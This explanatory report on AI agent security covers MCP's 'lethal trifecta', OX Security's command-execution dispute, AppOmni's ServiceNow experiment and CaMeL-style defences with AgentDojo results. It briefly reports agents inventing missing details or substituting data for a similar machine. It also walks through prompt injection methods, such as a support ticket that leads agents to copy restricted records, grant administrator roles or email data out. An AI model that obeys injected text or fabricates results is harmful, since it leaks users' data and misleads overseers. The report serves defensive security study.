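Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, which exposed the invoices in Microsoft's finance scenario. If any of the three is missing, an attacker can't steal data this way, but may still be able to do other harm, such as getting an agent to delete files.

The three capabilities can come from different servers. Suppose a user connects one server that reads private notes, another that fetches web pages and a third that sends email. A reviewer who considered each server alone might reasonably approve all of them, but the session has all their capabilities and so completes the trifecta. Adding one ordinary tool can therefore make a session dangerous even if the existing tools haven't changed, and no label on a single tool can show this.

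The maintainers cite a demonstration that combined a malicious calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. They consider the code tool crucial and point out that the danger would be the same if the host had a built-in ability to run code. MCP makes such combinations easier to assemble because people routinely use tools from several servers together.

One server can also supply more than one of the three. In the NSA's account of an incident involving GitHub's MCP server, users gave the server broad access to act for them in private and public repositories. Malicious or compromised tools could then read private material and publish it. Limiting permission to a single repository would have reduced the damage.

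Only the host sees the whole combination. A reader of Willison's newsletter suggested that the host track whether untrusted content has entered the session. Once it has, the host would block any action that could send data out, or require a person's approval. This doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack, but it does require someone to have classified the tools correctly.

The rule also has a drawback. In Microsoft's finance scenario, it would interrupt the agent every time it did its job, because the invoices are private, their supplier-written text is untrusted, and checking bank details sends information to an outside service. The company would need a narrower rule, perhaps one that let an account number leave without approval but not an invoice summary.

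### What changed in July 2026

The July 2026 version of MCP changed several of the ways a server can influence a host's model. Tool schemas can now use all of JSON Schema, the common language for describing such inputs, including alternatives, conditions and references to definitions elsewhere. For example, a travel tool could require a return date only for a return ticket. Developers can therefore describe valid inputs more exactly, which should reduce malformed calls.

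More expressive schemas also give hosts more to check. The project's May post says that software must not automatically follow references to outside addresses and should limit a schema's depth and validation time. If software followed those references automatically, a schema could bring in material that its reviewer never saw. A schema's extra rules do not guarantee stricter output, because constrained decoding may not enforce them.

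Tool lists are now easier to cache. A server specifies how long its list stays fresh and whether the host may share it between users. It should also return the tools in a stable order. The list may change over time or depend on the user's permissions, but it must not vary between connections or as a side effect of earlier requests. If a server follows this rule, a reviewer and an employee with the same permissions will see the same tools at any given time. This makes it more useful to compare the list with an approved copy, although a dishonest server can still break the rule.

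The new version also removes the protocol's own sessions, so each request carries all the information needed to process it. If a server must keep data between requests, such as the contents of a shopping basket, it gives the model an identifier, called a handle, to pass back in later calls. Kale (2026), who builds agent systems for companies, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that this moves enforcement from the protocol to developers and the machines where agents run. Kale warns that an attacker who gets hold of a handle has a valid credential.

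That is true of some servers but shouldn't be true of all. Under the specification's guidance, a server where users log in should treat a handle as only a name and check the caller's authorisation on every call. Possession of the handle is enough only when a server has no login, and the guidance then is to make handles hard to guess and limit their lifetime. A developer who skips the check will create the weakness Kale describes.

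The security company Akamai made a similar point before the release. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) summarises Akamai's view that the revision removes some risks in the protocol but gives developers and platform operators more responsibility. However, removing protocol sessions did not take away a defence against the lethal trifecta, because each session linked a host to only one server and did not show which servers' tools a model was using together.

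Some changes make enforcement easier. Requests sent over the web now carry the tool's name in a header, so a company's gateway can allow or block a tool without reading the whole request. Servers must reject a request if its header and body don't match. Akamai had listed such mismatches among the new risks because a gateway might approve one tool while the server ran another.

Servers can also ask the user a question, but only while handling a request that the user or agent started. The database company Supabase, quoted in the Model Context Protocol announcement, wants to use this to have users confirm the cost of a new project or approve a query that would delete data. Such questions are a good safeguard against mistakes but offer little protection from a malicious server, because the server writes the question and decides whether to ask it.

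### The deprecation of sampling

Sampling allowed a server to send a prompt to the host, which ran its model on the prompt and returned the answer. As noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* explains, a server's developer could use a language model this way without having a contract with a model provider or paying for tokens. The host's owner normally paid instead. Sampling was probably the most direct way in MCP for one component's author to send text to another component's model.

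The July version deprecates sampling, so it still works but new software shouldn't adopt it. It will remain available for at least twelve months, and removing it will take a separate proposal. In the meantime, according to the Model Context Protocol project's documentation for its Python development kit, a server must include any request for text from the host's model in its reply to an active call, and can no longer send the request unprompted.

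The recommended replacement for sampling is for the server to contact a model provider directly. The server's developer, rather than the host's owner, then pays for the model and takes responsibility for how the server uses it. With sampling, the host handled the prompt and could refuse it. When the server contacts the provider directly, the host cannot see what the server sends, which might include data from the user's call.

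The change partly addresses a complaint the NSA made in May. The agency said that MCP often reverses the usual pattern, in which clients send requests to servers, and so creates poorly understood attack paths. But a server's text still reaches the host's model through tool definitions and results.

### The dispute over starting local servers

Many tool servers run on the same computer as the host. The host starts each one by running a command from its configuration, and MCP's official development kits place no limits on that command. On 15 April 2026, OX Security published a report that treats this as a critical flaw in the protocol. Anthropic, which created MCP, had already told the company that the design was intentional.

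OX Security's researchers ran commands on six live commercial platforms. The company's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* lists ten resulting entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, most of them rated critical. The cases include AI applications that let an outsider influence the configuration, and coding agents that could change it in response to untrusted text. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw that Anthropic calls a feature* reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, independently confirmed the findings.

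The headline figure is much less certain than the flaw itself. OX found about 7,000 servers on public addresses and extrapolated to an upper figure of 200,000. Its other large number, 150 million, is a count of downloads, not organisations. OX also sells products that detect the problem, which is a reason to read its estimates carefully but doesn't cast doubt on its findings on the six platforms.

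OX first contacted Anthropic on 7 January. Anthropic replied, as quoted in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, that the behaviour is an explicit part of how local servers work and that the design "does represent a secure default". VentureBeat notes that this characterisation comes from OX, and that the only word Anthropic itself put on the record was "expected". On 16 January, Anthropic updated its security guidance to recommend caution with local servers. OX's researchers said the update fixed nothing.

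Other projects gave similar answers. LangChain, a popular agent framework, said application authors must validate input from untrusted sources. FastMCP, a toolkit for building servers, did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability, because the MCP specification calls for it. Google's team for Gemini-CLI, a coding agent, called it a known issue with no fix planned in the near term. Cursor's developers said users had to accept any change to the configuration.

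The flyingpenguin post, whose author promotes a rival product, describes the agreement between these companies as a sign of shallow thinking about threats. The agreement is weak evidence for either side. FastMCP based its answer on the specification, so that answer can't independently confirm that the specification is sound. Projects built on the same design also shared a reason not to call it defective.

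The Model Context Protocol project's security policy gives a fuller defence. A local server can already run code once the user has started it, so the development kit doesn't try to protect the host from a malicious one. The policy states that the local transport "is not a sandbox" and makes whoever runs servers with reduced privileges responsible for isolating them. This is a reasonable answer where the server is malicious, but it doesn't fully address OX's cases, in which the main question is how an outsider came to influence the command.

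### Fixing the shared layer or leaving it to hosts

OX proposed four changes. Hosts would start servers from a declared manifest instead of a free-form command, the official kits would block high-risk programs by default, and developers would have to turn on a clearly marked dangerous mode to build a command from changing inputs. Marketplaces would require security manifests signed by developers with verified identities. Anthropic declined all four, according to flyingpenguin. The announcement of the July revision mentions none of them.

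The main argument for a shared fix is that many separate projects have made the same error, so blaming each developer explains little and helps few users. Patching one application leaves the next one exposed, because a new local server starts with the same default. A change in the official kits would reach every project that installed the update, including those whose maintainers never read the report. Carter Rees, an AI executive at the company Reputation, gave Anthropic some credit for its new advice but told VentureBeat that "Guidance is not an architectural control."

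The case of Flowise, a tool for building agents, supports this argument. Its developers had restricted which commands users could run, as Anthropic expected of them, but OX's researchers got past the restriction. Teams that take the problem less seriously than Flowise's did are unlikely to do better.

But Flowise also shows a weakness in OX's proposal to put a list of permitted programs in the official kits. That list might fail in the same way, and every project would then share the fault. The transport's purpose is to start programs chosen by the user. Anthropic's strongest technical argument, as VentureBeat presents it, is that restrictions at this level would either prevent the transport from doing that or move the problem into whatever program it starts.

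A host application's developer also knows who could have written a command, which can't be determined from within a shared kit. On a programmer's own computer, anyone able to edit the configuration can probably run commands already, so a restriction may add little, but the same configuration field is dangerous on a public website where strangers can fill it in. The kit receives an identical command in both cases, while the application's developer can choose a suitable sandbox or remove the field. Some exposed systems were also running in places their makers hadn't intended. OX found 915 publicly reachable copies of LangFlow, an agent builder that flyingpenguin describes as designed for local use.

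Anthropic and OX rely on different threat models. Anthropic's assumes that only trusted people control the configuration, and OX found products in which that assumption was false. A shared layer can't make the assumption true, but it could make developers notice that they are relying on it, so the marked dangerous mode is the hardest of OX's proposals to reject. It would leave local servers working and keep the decision with the person who knows the context, though it would cause some inconvenience and break some code. It wouldn't replace a sandbox, because some developers would switch the mode on without much thought.

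Leaving safety enforcement to hosts also pushes responsibility onto the wider open-source community, according to Assured (2026). Large companies can employ people to isolate servers and follow security notices, but the maintainer of a small free project often can't. Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation in December 2025, so one company no longer formally controls changes to the standard. The project now has a Security Interest Group, which, according to its charter, examines threats, develops a shared threat model and passes problems to the responsible group.

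### What people approve

Cursor's reply to OX depends on a person clicking "accept", and the MCP specification similarly recommends that someone always be able to refuse a tool call. Confirmation prompts can fail because they show too little, as Cursor's did in Invariant Labs' 2025 experiment, or because the user's approval covers more than they intended.

OX tested the second problem with Claude Code, running an older, smaller model, Haiku 3.5. A malicious server requested a harmless file, and the user chose the "always allow" option. The server then requested a sensitive file and received it without another prompt. According to OX's summary, reported by Muncaster, Anthropic replied that this was the documented behaviour once a user had chosen that option. It added that a model's ability to detect malicious content is a best-effort measure, not a security boundary.

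Anthropic is right about the model, and a newer one might have refused the second request under the same permission. The choice of permission is harder to defend. A person looking at one harmless file cannot easily judge every later request. If the permission had covered only that file or its folder, a request for a sensitive file elsewhere would have triggered a new prompt.

Users have good reasons to choose "always allow". The cautious defaults for annotations treat unlabelled tools as potentially destructive, so a host that asked about every potentially destructive tool would have to ask about every unlabelled one. People who have to approve dozens of ordinary calls will probably stop reading the prompts or look for a way to switch them off, so adding prompts can reduce scrutiny.

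VentureBeat argues that approving a configuration change isn't informed consent if the prompt doesn't say that the change will run a command. Windsurf, another coding agent that OX tested, showed no prompt. The NSA adds that some MCP software can't record approvals.

These cases show how approval prompts fail, but they don't measure how often an attentive user catches a bad tool call. They give no reason to abandon prompts for actions that are rare, serious and easy to understand. A user can make a real decision about whether to delete three listed files, but most users can't judge whether to trust a server indefinitely, because they have no way to predict what its developer will do.

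### How the NSA divides the work

The NSA's May 2026 information sheet assigns duties at every level but gives most of the immediate work to those who build and run MCP systems. It criticises the protocol's loose design and calls for clearer specifications. It says the protocol has no way to exchange role-based permissions when a connection starts and no binding rules for renewing and cancelling access tokens. These criticisms predate the July revision, which tightened several authorisation rules but still generally relies on developers to enforce safety.

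Developers have to check every input against a schema, an expected range and the context in which the tool will use it. The NSA also wants them to sign sensitive messages and give them an expiry time, so that nobody can alter them or send them again later. Each tool should run with only the permissions it needs. Logs should record the exact inputs and who made the request, or investigators may be unable to reconstruct what happened.

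The NSA recommends that organisations using MCP prefer servers that are still maintained, review the code if they can, keep an inventory of the servers they use, search their networks for any that staff installed without permission, and filter outgoing traffic. It notes that they can apply most of its recommendations with standard tools such as proxies and sandboxes, without waiting for the protocol to change.

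Some of these duties can't pass to the developer. The NSA gives the example of a simple weather server that an organisation installs without restrictions and later uses to process sensitive information about people or assets at a location. The server's code may be as safe as before, but its developer can't know about the new use.

The NSA also recommends grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle. Tools for health or financial records would run under tighter control, separately from tools that work with public data. This addresses the lethal trifecta more directly than a label does, because it can keep strangers' text and private records in separate sessions. But many useful agents need both. An agent that plans a trip, for example, has to search the web and may need to read the user's calendar.

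For guidance on agents in general, the NSA refers readers to *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which six government agencies released jointly at the end of April 2026. The NSA's own sheet focuses on MCP, but one of the risks it covers arises in any pipeline with several agents: one agent may assume that another's output is valid without checking it. The NSA advises treating every output as untrusted input to the next stage, even when it comes from a component the organisation has already vetted.

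## ServiceNow agents that recruit one another by description

A model can hand work to another agent much as it calls a tool, by reading a name and description and deciding whether they fit the task. But the other agent has its own model, which interprets the request and may have tools the sender lacks. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni reported that the text of one support ticket could set off a chain of such requests on ServiceNow, a platform organisations use to run help desks and other internal services.

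Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, had been studying Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI product. Its customers deploy agents that summarise tickets, update records and send email. The agents can call on each other for help, even if nobody has placed them together in a workflow.

### How the agents find one another

An agent's builder gives it a name, a description, a role and a list of steps. According to ServiceNow's *Create an AI agent*, the model analyses this text to determine the agent's purpose, and Now Assist can write the text. The guide's sample instructions include a tool for checking with other agents.

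When an agent needs help, a component called the orchestrator looks for the most suitable agent. ServiceNow's *Understand AI agents* puts the ideal number of agents in a workflow at eight to ten. If there are more, the orchestrator narrows the list before choosing. An agent's description therefore probably affects how often it gets work, as a tool's description does.

Costello found that three default settings made this possible:

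- The default model supported agent discovery, as did the alternative that customers could choose at the time.
- The platform put agents in the same team if a customer deployed them to the same chat assistant.
- The platform marked each agent as discoverable when the customer published it.

All three defaults are convenient, and a customer might want them all. But a customer who published a ticket summariser and a record editor to the same assistant also connected the two agents to each other, often without realising it.

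### The ticket experiment

Costello used two agents that ServiceNow supplies ready-made. The ticket agent reads and summarises incident tickets, and the record agent can read, create and update many kinds of record. Only an administrator could use them. Costello also created an ordinary user who could open tickets but couldn't read other people's. The test went as follows:

1. The ordinary user opened a ticket that contained instructions for an agent.
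2. The administrator had the ticket agent carry out its normal task on that ticket.
3. The ticket agent followed the instructions and recruited the record agent to do what it couldn't do itself.
4. The record agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the ordinary user's ticket, where the user could read them.

AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection because the text sits in a record until an agent reads it for someone with more access. ServiceNow's own prompt injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, agents gave a user the administrator role or emailed the contents of records to an outside address.

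The report shows what was possible on a test system and names no victims. The AI Agent Index lists it as risk research, not as an incident. AppOmni (2025) launched a product that month to detect such attacks on ServiceNow, so it had a commercial interest in the finding.

Costello writes that the attack also works only when the agents' tools can act without a person's approval, a condition that isn't among the three defaults. The Hacker News (2025) reports that attackers can exploit Now Assist's default configurations, which is a little too broad because the defaults let the agents find each other, but someone also had to let the record agent make changes unsupervised.

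### Whose permissions the record agent used

By default, a ServiceNow agent runs as a "dynamic user", taking on the identity of whoever invoked it. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* explains that the invoker can be a person, an automatic trigger or a parent agent. The experiment was a case of the confused deputy problem with an extra agent in the middle. The administrator's identity passed to the ticket agent and then to the record agent. The two agents had the same permissions but different tools, and the ticket's author was able to use both the administrator's permissions and the record agent's tools.

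A customer can instead give an agent a fixed identity with its own roles. This can restrict an agent that administrators use, but it can also let an agent do things its user could not, which is partly why ServiceNow offers fixed identities.

A third option, which ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* describes, keeps the invoker's identity but limits the roles that come with it:

agent's roles = invoker's roles ∩ approved roles

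The symbol ∩ means that the agent gets only the roles in both sets. If an administrator can edit tickets, manage users and view payroll, and the approved list contains only ticket editing, the agent can only edit tickets. A mask like this should have stopped the record agent from making someone an administrator. It might not have stopped the copying, because reading and updating tickets is the record agent's job.

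Access control lists wouldn't have stopped it either, because on ServiceNow they determine who may start an agent, and the administrator was allowed to start both.

### ServiceNow's answer

ServiceNow's security team told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and the company updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. By contrast, it patched a flaw Costello found in the same period that let someone without a login impersonate a user. The Hacker News (2026) reports that ServiceNow had patched most of the systems it hosts by 30 October 2025, and CyberScoop adds that the company had no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw before the fix.

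The distinction is reasonable, because the software in the impersonation case did something it should never do, while the agents in the ticket experiment did what their settings allowed. But new documentation mainly helps customers who read it, and the people most at risk from a default are those who don't know it exists. Costello says that even many platform administrators don't know about the components that connect the agents.

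ServiceNow changed a related default in 2026. On newly activated systems, nobody can use an agent until an administrator has created a rule that permits it, whereas earlier versions allowed access unless a rule restricted it. Customers who upgrade an existing system have to opt in. This closes a gap, but the administrator in Costello's test would also have passed the new check. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI Agents release notes* for that version mention no change to the automatic teams or to discoverability within them.

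Costello recommends that customers require approval for any tool that changes records or sends email, and group agents into separate teams by task. Approval could work better here than it does for many tool calls, because an administrator who asked for a summary would have reason to question a request to edit a ticket. Separate teams limit which other agents a misled agent can recruit, though a ticket can still mislead the first agent.

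### Where a request loses its author

The same thing can happen when nobody means any harm. Suppose an employee, Priya, reports a broken projector, and a support manager, Sam, uses an agent to handle the ticket.

| Step | What happens | Whose name is on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Priya writes in a ticket that the projector in room 4 is broken and Thursday's meeting needs another room. | Priya |
| 2 | Sam asks the ticket agent to summarise the ticket. | Sam |
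| 3 | The ticket agent treats the room change as a task and asks the booking agent to find a room for Thursday's meeting. | Sam |
| 4 | The booking agent, running as Sam, reserves the boardroom, which only managers may book. | Sam |

Until step 3, anyone who opened the ticket could see that Priya had asked for the room. The ticket agent's message at step 3 contains the request but not Priya's name, and it is sent under Sam's identity, so the booking agent can't tell that Sam asked only for a summary. Priya now has a room without having had permission to book it, and the calendar shows that Sam booked it.

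An investigator could probably work this out, but only by combining records. ServiceNow's reference guide lists tables for each run's plan, its tasks, the messages to and from people, and the tools the agents used. Another table registers the entry points from which someone can invoke an agent, which in this example would be Sam's conversation. The guide doesn't describe any of these tables as recording who wrote the text an agent read, so the investigator would have to identify the ticket that mattered and then look up its author.

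Administrators can also see the names of individual agents in the logs. That would lead them to the booking agent, but not to Priya.

Six government agencies describe a more serious version in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). In their scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The agent acts under its own trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and the organisation takes longer to notice. The agencies recommend keeping a unified log of all exchanges between agents, making delegations expire, and recording who granted what.

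Such a log would show that the ticket agent had asked the booking agent for a room. To show that the idea came from Priya, each message between agents would also need to carry its source. The platform should fill in that field, because it knows who wrote the ticket and a model might get it wrong. The booking agent could then apply the rule that David C relays, drop to Priya's permissions and ask Sam before reserving the boardroom. (CaMeL, a design that uses schemas as a defence, tracks where data came from in a more thorough way.)

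### Agent cards

The agents in Costello's test all belonged to one platform with one administrator. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, is an open standard for agents that different companies build and run. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that version 1.0 became final on 12 March 2026 and that the project moved in August to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP.

An agent advertises itself through an agent card, a file at a standard web address. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the required fields, which include the agent's name, description, version, skills, and the addresses where others can reach it. Each skill has a name, description, and tags. An agent that needs help reads the card and decides whether to delegate. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that no human has to arrange the handoff.

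The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents work together without revealing their plans or how their tools work, so competitors can cooperate without exposing their software. An agent choosing a partner therefore has to rely largely on the description written by the partner's owner, just as a model relies on descriptions when it chooses between two weather tools.

An administrator can also let outside platforms use ServiceNow's agents. ServiceNow then gives each agent a card and requires callers to log in. The defaults for outside access are more cautious than those within a team. For example, the *Microsoft Teams chat management AI agent* is closed to third-party agents until someone changes the setting.

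Version 1.0 of A2A added signatures to the cards, much like those on software packages. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the signer and the verifier first convert the card to a standard form, so that the same card always produces identical text, and the signature identifies the public key needed to check it.

Signing matters because an agent fetches the card before it has any reason to trust the other agent. *Card Signing*, from the agent framework AG2, points out that someone who altered a card could redirect calls to another computer or remove a login requirement.

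But according to the summary of the specification in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, publishers may sign their cards but don't have to, and agents that read the cards should verify any signature they find. Each operator has to decide whose signatures to accept, where to get the keys and what to do when a publisher withdraws a key.

A signed card, like a signed package, can still come from a careless or dishonest publisher. The signature also identifies the agent that offers help, not the person whose words led to the request. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) therefore goes too far in crediting signed cards with "ensuring trust in multi-agent workflows". Signed cards would have made no difference in Costello's experiment, because every agent in it was genuine.

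### Failures without an attacker

Agents often fail one another even when everyone involved is honest. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) identified 14 kinds of failure by closely reading about 150 traces, which are full records of what the agents in a system wrote and did. They then used a language model to look for these failures in more than 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks.

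| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent repeats a finished step or doesn't know when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent ignores another's input or fails to ask for missing information |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | An agent approves faulty work or ends the task too early |

These percentages are shares of the failures found, not of all tasks. The middle category is broader than its name suggests. Its largest item, at 13.2% of all failures, is an agent whose actions don't match its own reasoning, which can happen to an agent working alone. Without that item, the category drops from about a third of failures to about 19%. The systems date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may fail less often or in other ways.

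In one trace, a supervisor agent asked a phone agent to log in to an account. The two agents could read each other's messages, but the phone agent didn't pass on information the supervisor needed about the username format, and the supervisor didn't ask for it. After several attempts, the supervisor marked the task as failed.

### Would a fixed message format help?

A fixed format would probably have prevented the failed login. If the phone agent's input schema had described the username as a phone number, the supervisor would have had the information it needed to send the right value. A required field works well when a developer can predict what the receiving agent will need.

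A schema helps much less with the other failures. An agent can still ignore a well-formed message, and a schema can't make an agent act on its own reasoning. Cemri and colleagues are sceptical for a similar reason. They acknowledge that MCP and A2A standardise messages between agents from different suppliers, but the failures they observed also occurred between agents that shared a framework and could exchange text without trouble.

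A format can also hide a failure. If the supervisor must fill in a username it doesn't know, it may invent one, much as Focus Technology's agent filled in a buyer's background without searching for it. The next agent then receives a complete message and has less reason to ask questions. Yang and colleagues found that models often adopt a subagent's false result, and the six agencies describe a cascade in which agents accept one another's hallucinated outputs as true.

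The format should therefore let an agent report that it doesn't know something and separate what it found from what it assumed. Model developers have their own rules about how much authority the receiving model should give the report.

A developer could test whether a schema helps by running the same tasks with the schema and with free text, then comparing how many final results were wrong. Counting malformed messages instead would make the schema look successful whether or not it helped.

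## CaMeL, a design that uses schemas as a defence

A schema between two models can also protect a pipeline by keeping text out. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed having a model without tools read untrusted text, so that the model with tools never sees it. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, adds a program that tracks where each piece of data came from.

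### Two models and a controller

In Willison's proposal, a privileged model takes the user's request and decides which tools to use. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, and the designer assumes that an attacker may take it over at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools and carries data between the models. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the sequence is:

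1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name `$VAR1` and tells the model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the user sees the summary.

If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, the quarantined model may try to follow it but has no tool for doing so. Willison allowed one exception to the rule that the privileged model never sees the quarantined model's output. If the quarantined model only chooses from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check the answer and pass it to the privileged model. An attacker might change which category the quarantined model picks but couldn't add any text to it.

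Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single mistake that leaked untrusted text to the privileged model would also undo the protection.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), the paper that introduced CaMeL, identified another weakness in the proposal. Willison (2025) describes the paper's example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to extract the address, and altered notes could lead it to return someone else's. The document would then go to the wrong person, even though every step ran as planned.

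### Sending Bob the document

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", keeps the two models but has the privileged one, here called the planner, write a complete program before any tool runs. The planner sees the user's request and the tool definitions. For Bob's document, the program might look roughly like this:

```python
notes = find_notes("last meeting with Bob")

details = ask_quarantined_model(
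    "Which document did Bob want, and where should it go?",
    notes,
    schema={"document": str, "address": EmailAddress},
)

file = fetch_document(details.document)
send_email(to=details.address, attachment=file)
```

The planner sets the schema, and the quarantined model has to answer in it. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program:

1. It fetches the notes and labels them as coming from a file that other people can edit.
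2. It gives the question, the notes and the schema to the quarantined model, which returns a document name and an address. The interpreter labels both as derived from the notes.
3. It fetches the document, whose label includes the people allowed to read it.
4. Before sending anything, it runs the policy for `send_email`.

A policy is a Python function that receives the requested tool call, the arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026).

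The labels have to survive when the program combines data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a simple rule for this in FIDES, a related system from Microsoft. For a value made from x and y:

readers = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

possible writers = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

Only people who may read both parts may read the result, but anyone who could have written either part may have influenced it.

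A sensible policy for Bob's request would allow the email only if the recipient already has permission to read the attachment. If Bob is on the document's list of readers, the message goes through, while an attacker's address fails the check. If Bob doesn't have access yet, his real address fails too, and the system can ask the user to approve it. CaMeL stops the message when an address fails the check, but it doesn't determine which address is correct, so the user still has to recognise a wrong one.

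This policy leaves a smaller risk. Altered notes could name a different document that Bob is also allowed to read, and the policy would allow it.

### What the schema blocks

In CaMeL, the planner finishes the program before the quarantined model reads anything, so that model's reply can't add a step. The schema only has to stop a paragraph of text from appearing where the program expects an address. A wrong address still has the right type and passes the schema check, so CaMeL also needs the labels.

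The defence depends more on schemas when the planner has to read a reply before deciding what to do next. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that lets only numbers, yes/no values and choices from a fixed list reach the planner. In its shopping example, the agent needs to know what customers think of a product, but a review could contain instructions. The quarantined model therefore reads each review and passes the planner only two whole numbers, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant the review is.

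Attack success fell to zero in their three case studies, which also covered calendar scheduling and bug fixing. But they count an attack only if it changes the agent's task, so their threat model excludes a fake review that gets a product a score of ten out of ten. Such a review might matter just as much to a shopper.

FIDES ranks types by how much information they can carry, from yes/no values up through fixed lists to free text. A field with n permitted values carries at most log₂(n) bits, which is one bit for a yes/no field and three for a list of eight options. A policy can allow an action based on a yes/no answer from an untrusted email but refuse one based on free text.

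In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, put it in the calendar. The planner learns only whether there is a request. A separate query extracts the details, which go to the calendar tool without the planner seeing them. A malicious email could still put a false meeting in the calendar. Small answers can also add up to a longer message, so Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists.

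### Reporting that information is missing

If the notes don't contain Bob's address, a quarantined model that has to supply one may invent it, much as Focus Technology's agent invented a buyer's background. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) includes programs whose schemas have a yes/no field called `have_enough_info`. In one case, a user asks which of a chiller's sensors could help detect an overheating compressor, and the quarantined model uses the field to report whether the tools returned enough information to answer.

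A yes/no value is less helpful than an explanation of what is missing, but it is safer. The explanation would be free text from a model that an attacker may control, and a planner that read it could follow an injected instruction. *Kaer* (2026) shows this trade-off in a system that replans when a step fails. Free-text failure reports let the system complete some tasks it otherwise couldn't, but they also became a more effective route for attacks than the ordinary data.

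The `have_enough_info` field is useful only if something checks it. The chiller programs request it but never test it. They ask the quarantined model to mention anything missing in the text, accept the answer regardless, and then check that answer with another model call. For Bob's request, the program should stop if the field is false. An attacker could make it false on purpose, but a failed task is better than sending a document to a stranger.

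### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack environments. Researchers run the tasks with and without injected instructions in the data. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) report that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks. This is weak evidence, because the CaMeL paper has more than one version and Tallam and Miller don't say which one the figure comes from. Their reference for CaMeL also leads to an unrelated paper about poisoned training data.

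Later reruns by other researchers are clearer. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks, with its policies on and off. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of an adapted version of CaMeL on the whole benchmark.

| Test | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2, policies off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
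| Same model, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| Same model, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| *SecureClaw*, adapted CaMeL | 29 of 97 | 0 of 629 |

With the policies off, the split between the models and the fixed program stopped all but five of 622 attacks. Turning the policies on stopped those five as well but cut the share of completed tasks from about two-thirds to 37.5%. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

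Both reruns come from researchers presenting a rival system, and the banking test is small. Some of its attack runs didn't finish, so the table omits them. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed an action that the task's program would never contain. CaMeL can easily stop these attacks, and an attacker who knew the design would probably choose others.

Two of the five successful attacks were in this supposedly easy group. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the planner wrote a program with a branch for each tool. The file's contents could then determine the action, which the two-model split is meant to prevent.

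The benefit is harder to see with the newest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and made 949 attack attempts per model. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and never with GPT-5.5. The researchers caution that the GPT-5.5 result may reflect weak attacks in the benchmark more than the model's resistance, because participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every frontier model tested. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, so rewording the attack shouldn't weaken it.

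The split also takes extra time and money. Tallam and Miller say it effectively doubles the number of model calls, and estimate that processing ten emails could take more than ten seconds at GPT-4's speed. The number of tokens doesn't have to double, because it depends on how much text each call contains. According to the CaMeL paper, the quarantined model can be smaller and cheaper than the planner. It could run on the user's own computer, which would keep private emails away from the planner's provider.

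### Tasks that stop working

Many tasks fail because the planner must commit to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected can try another tool, but CaMeL can only follow branches that the planner included. Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested it on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL without policies lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. In some runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar, and the program continued as normal.

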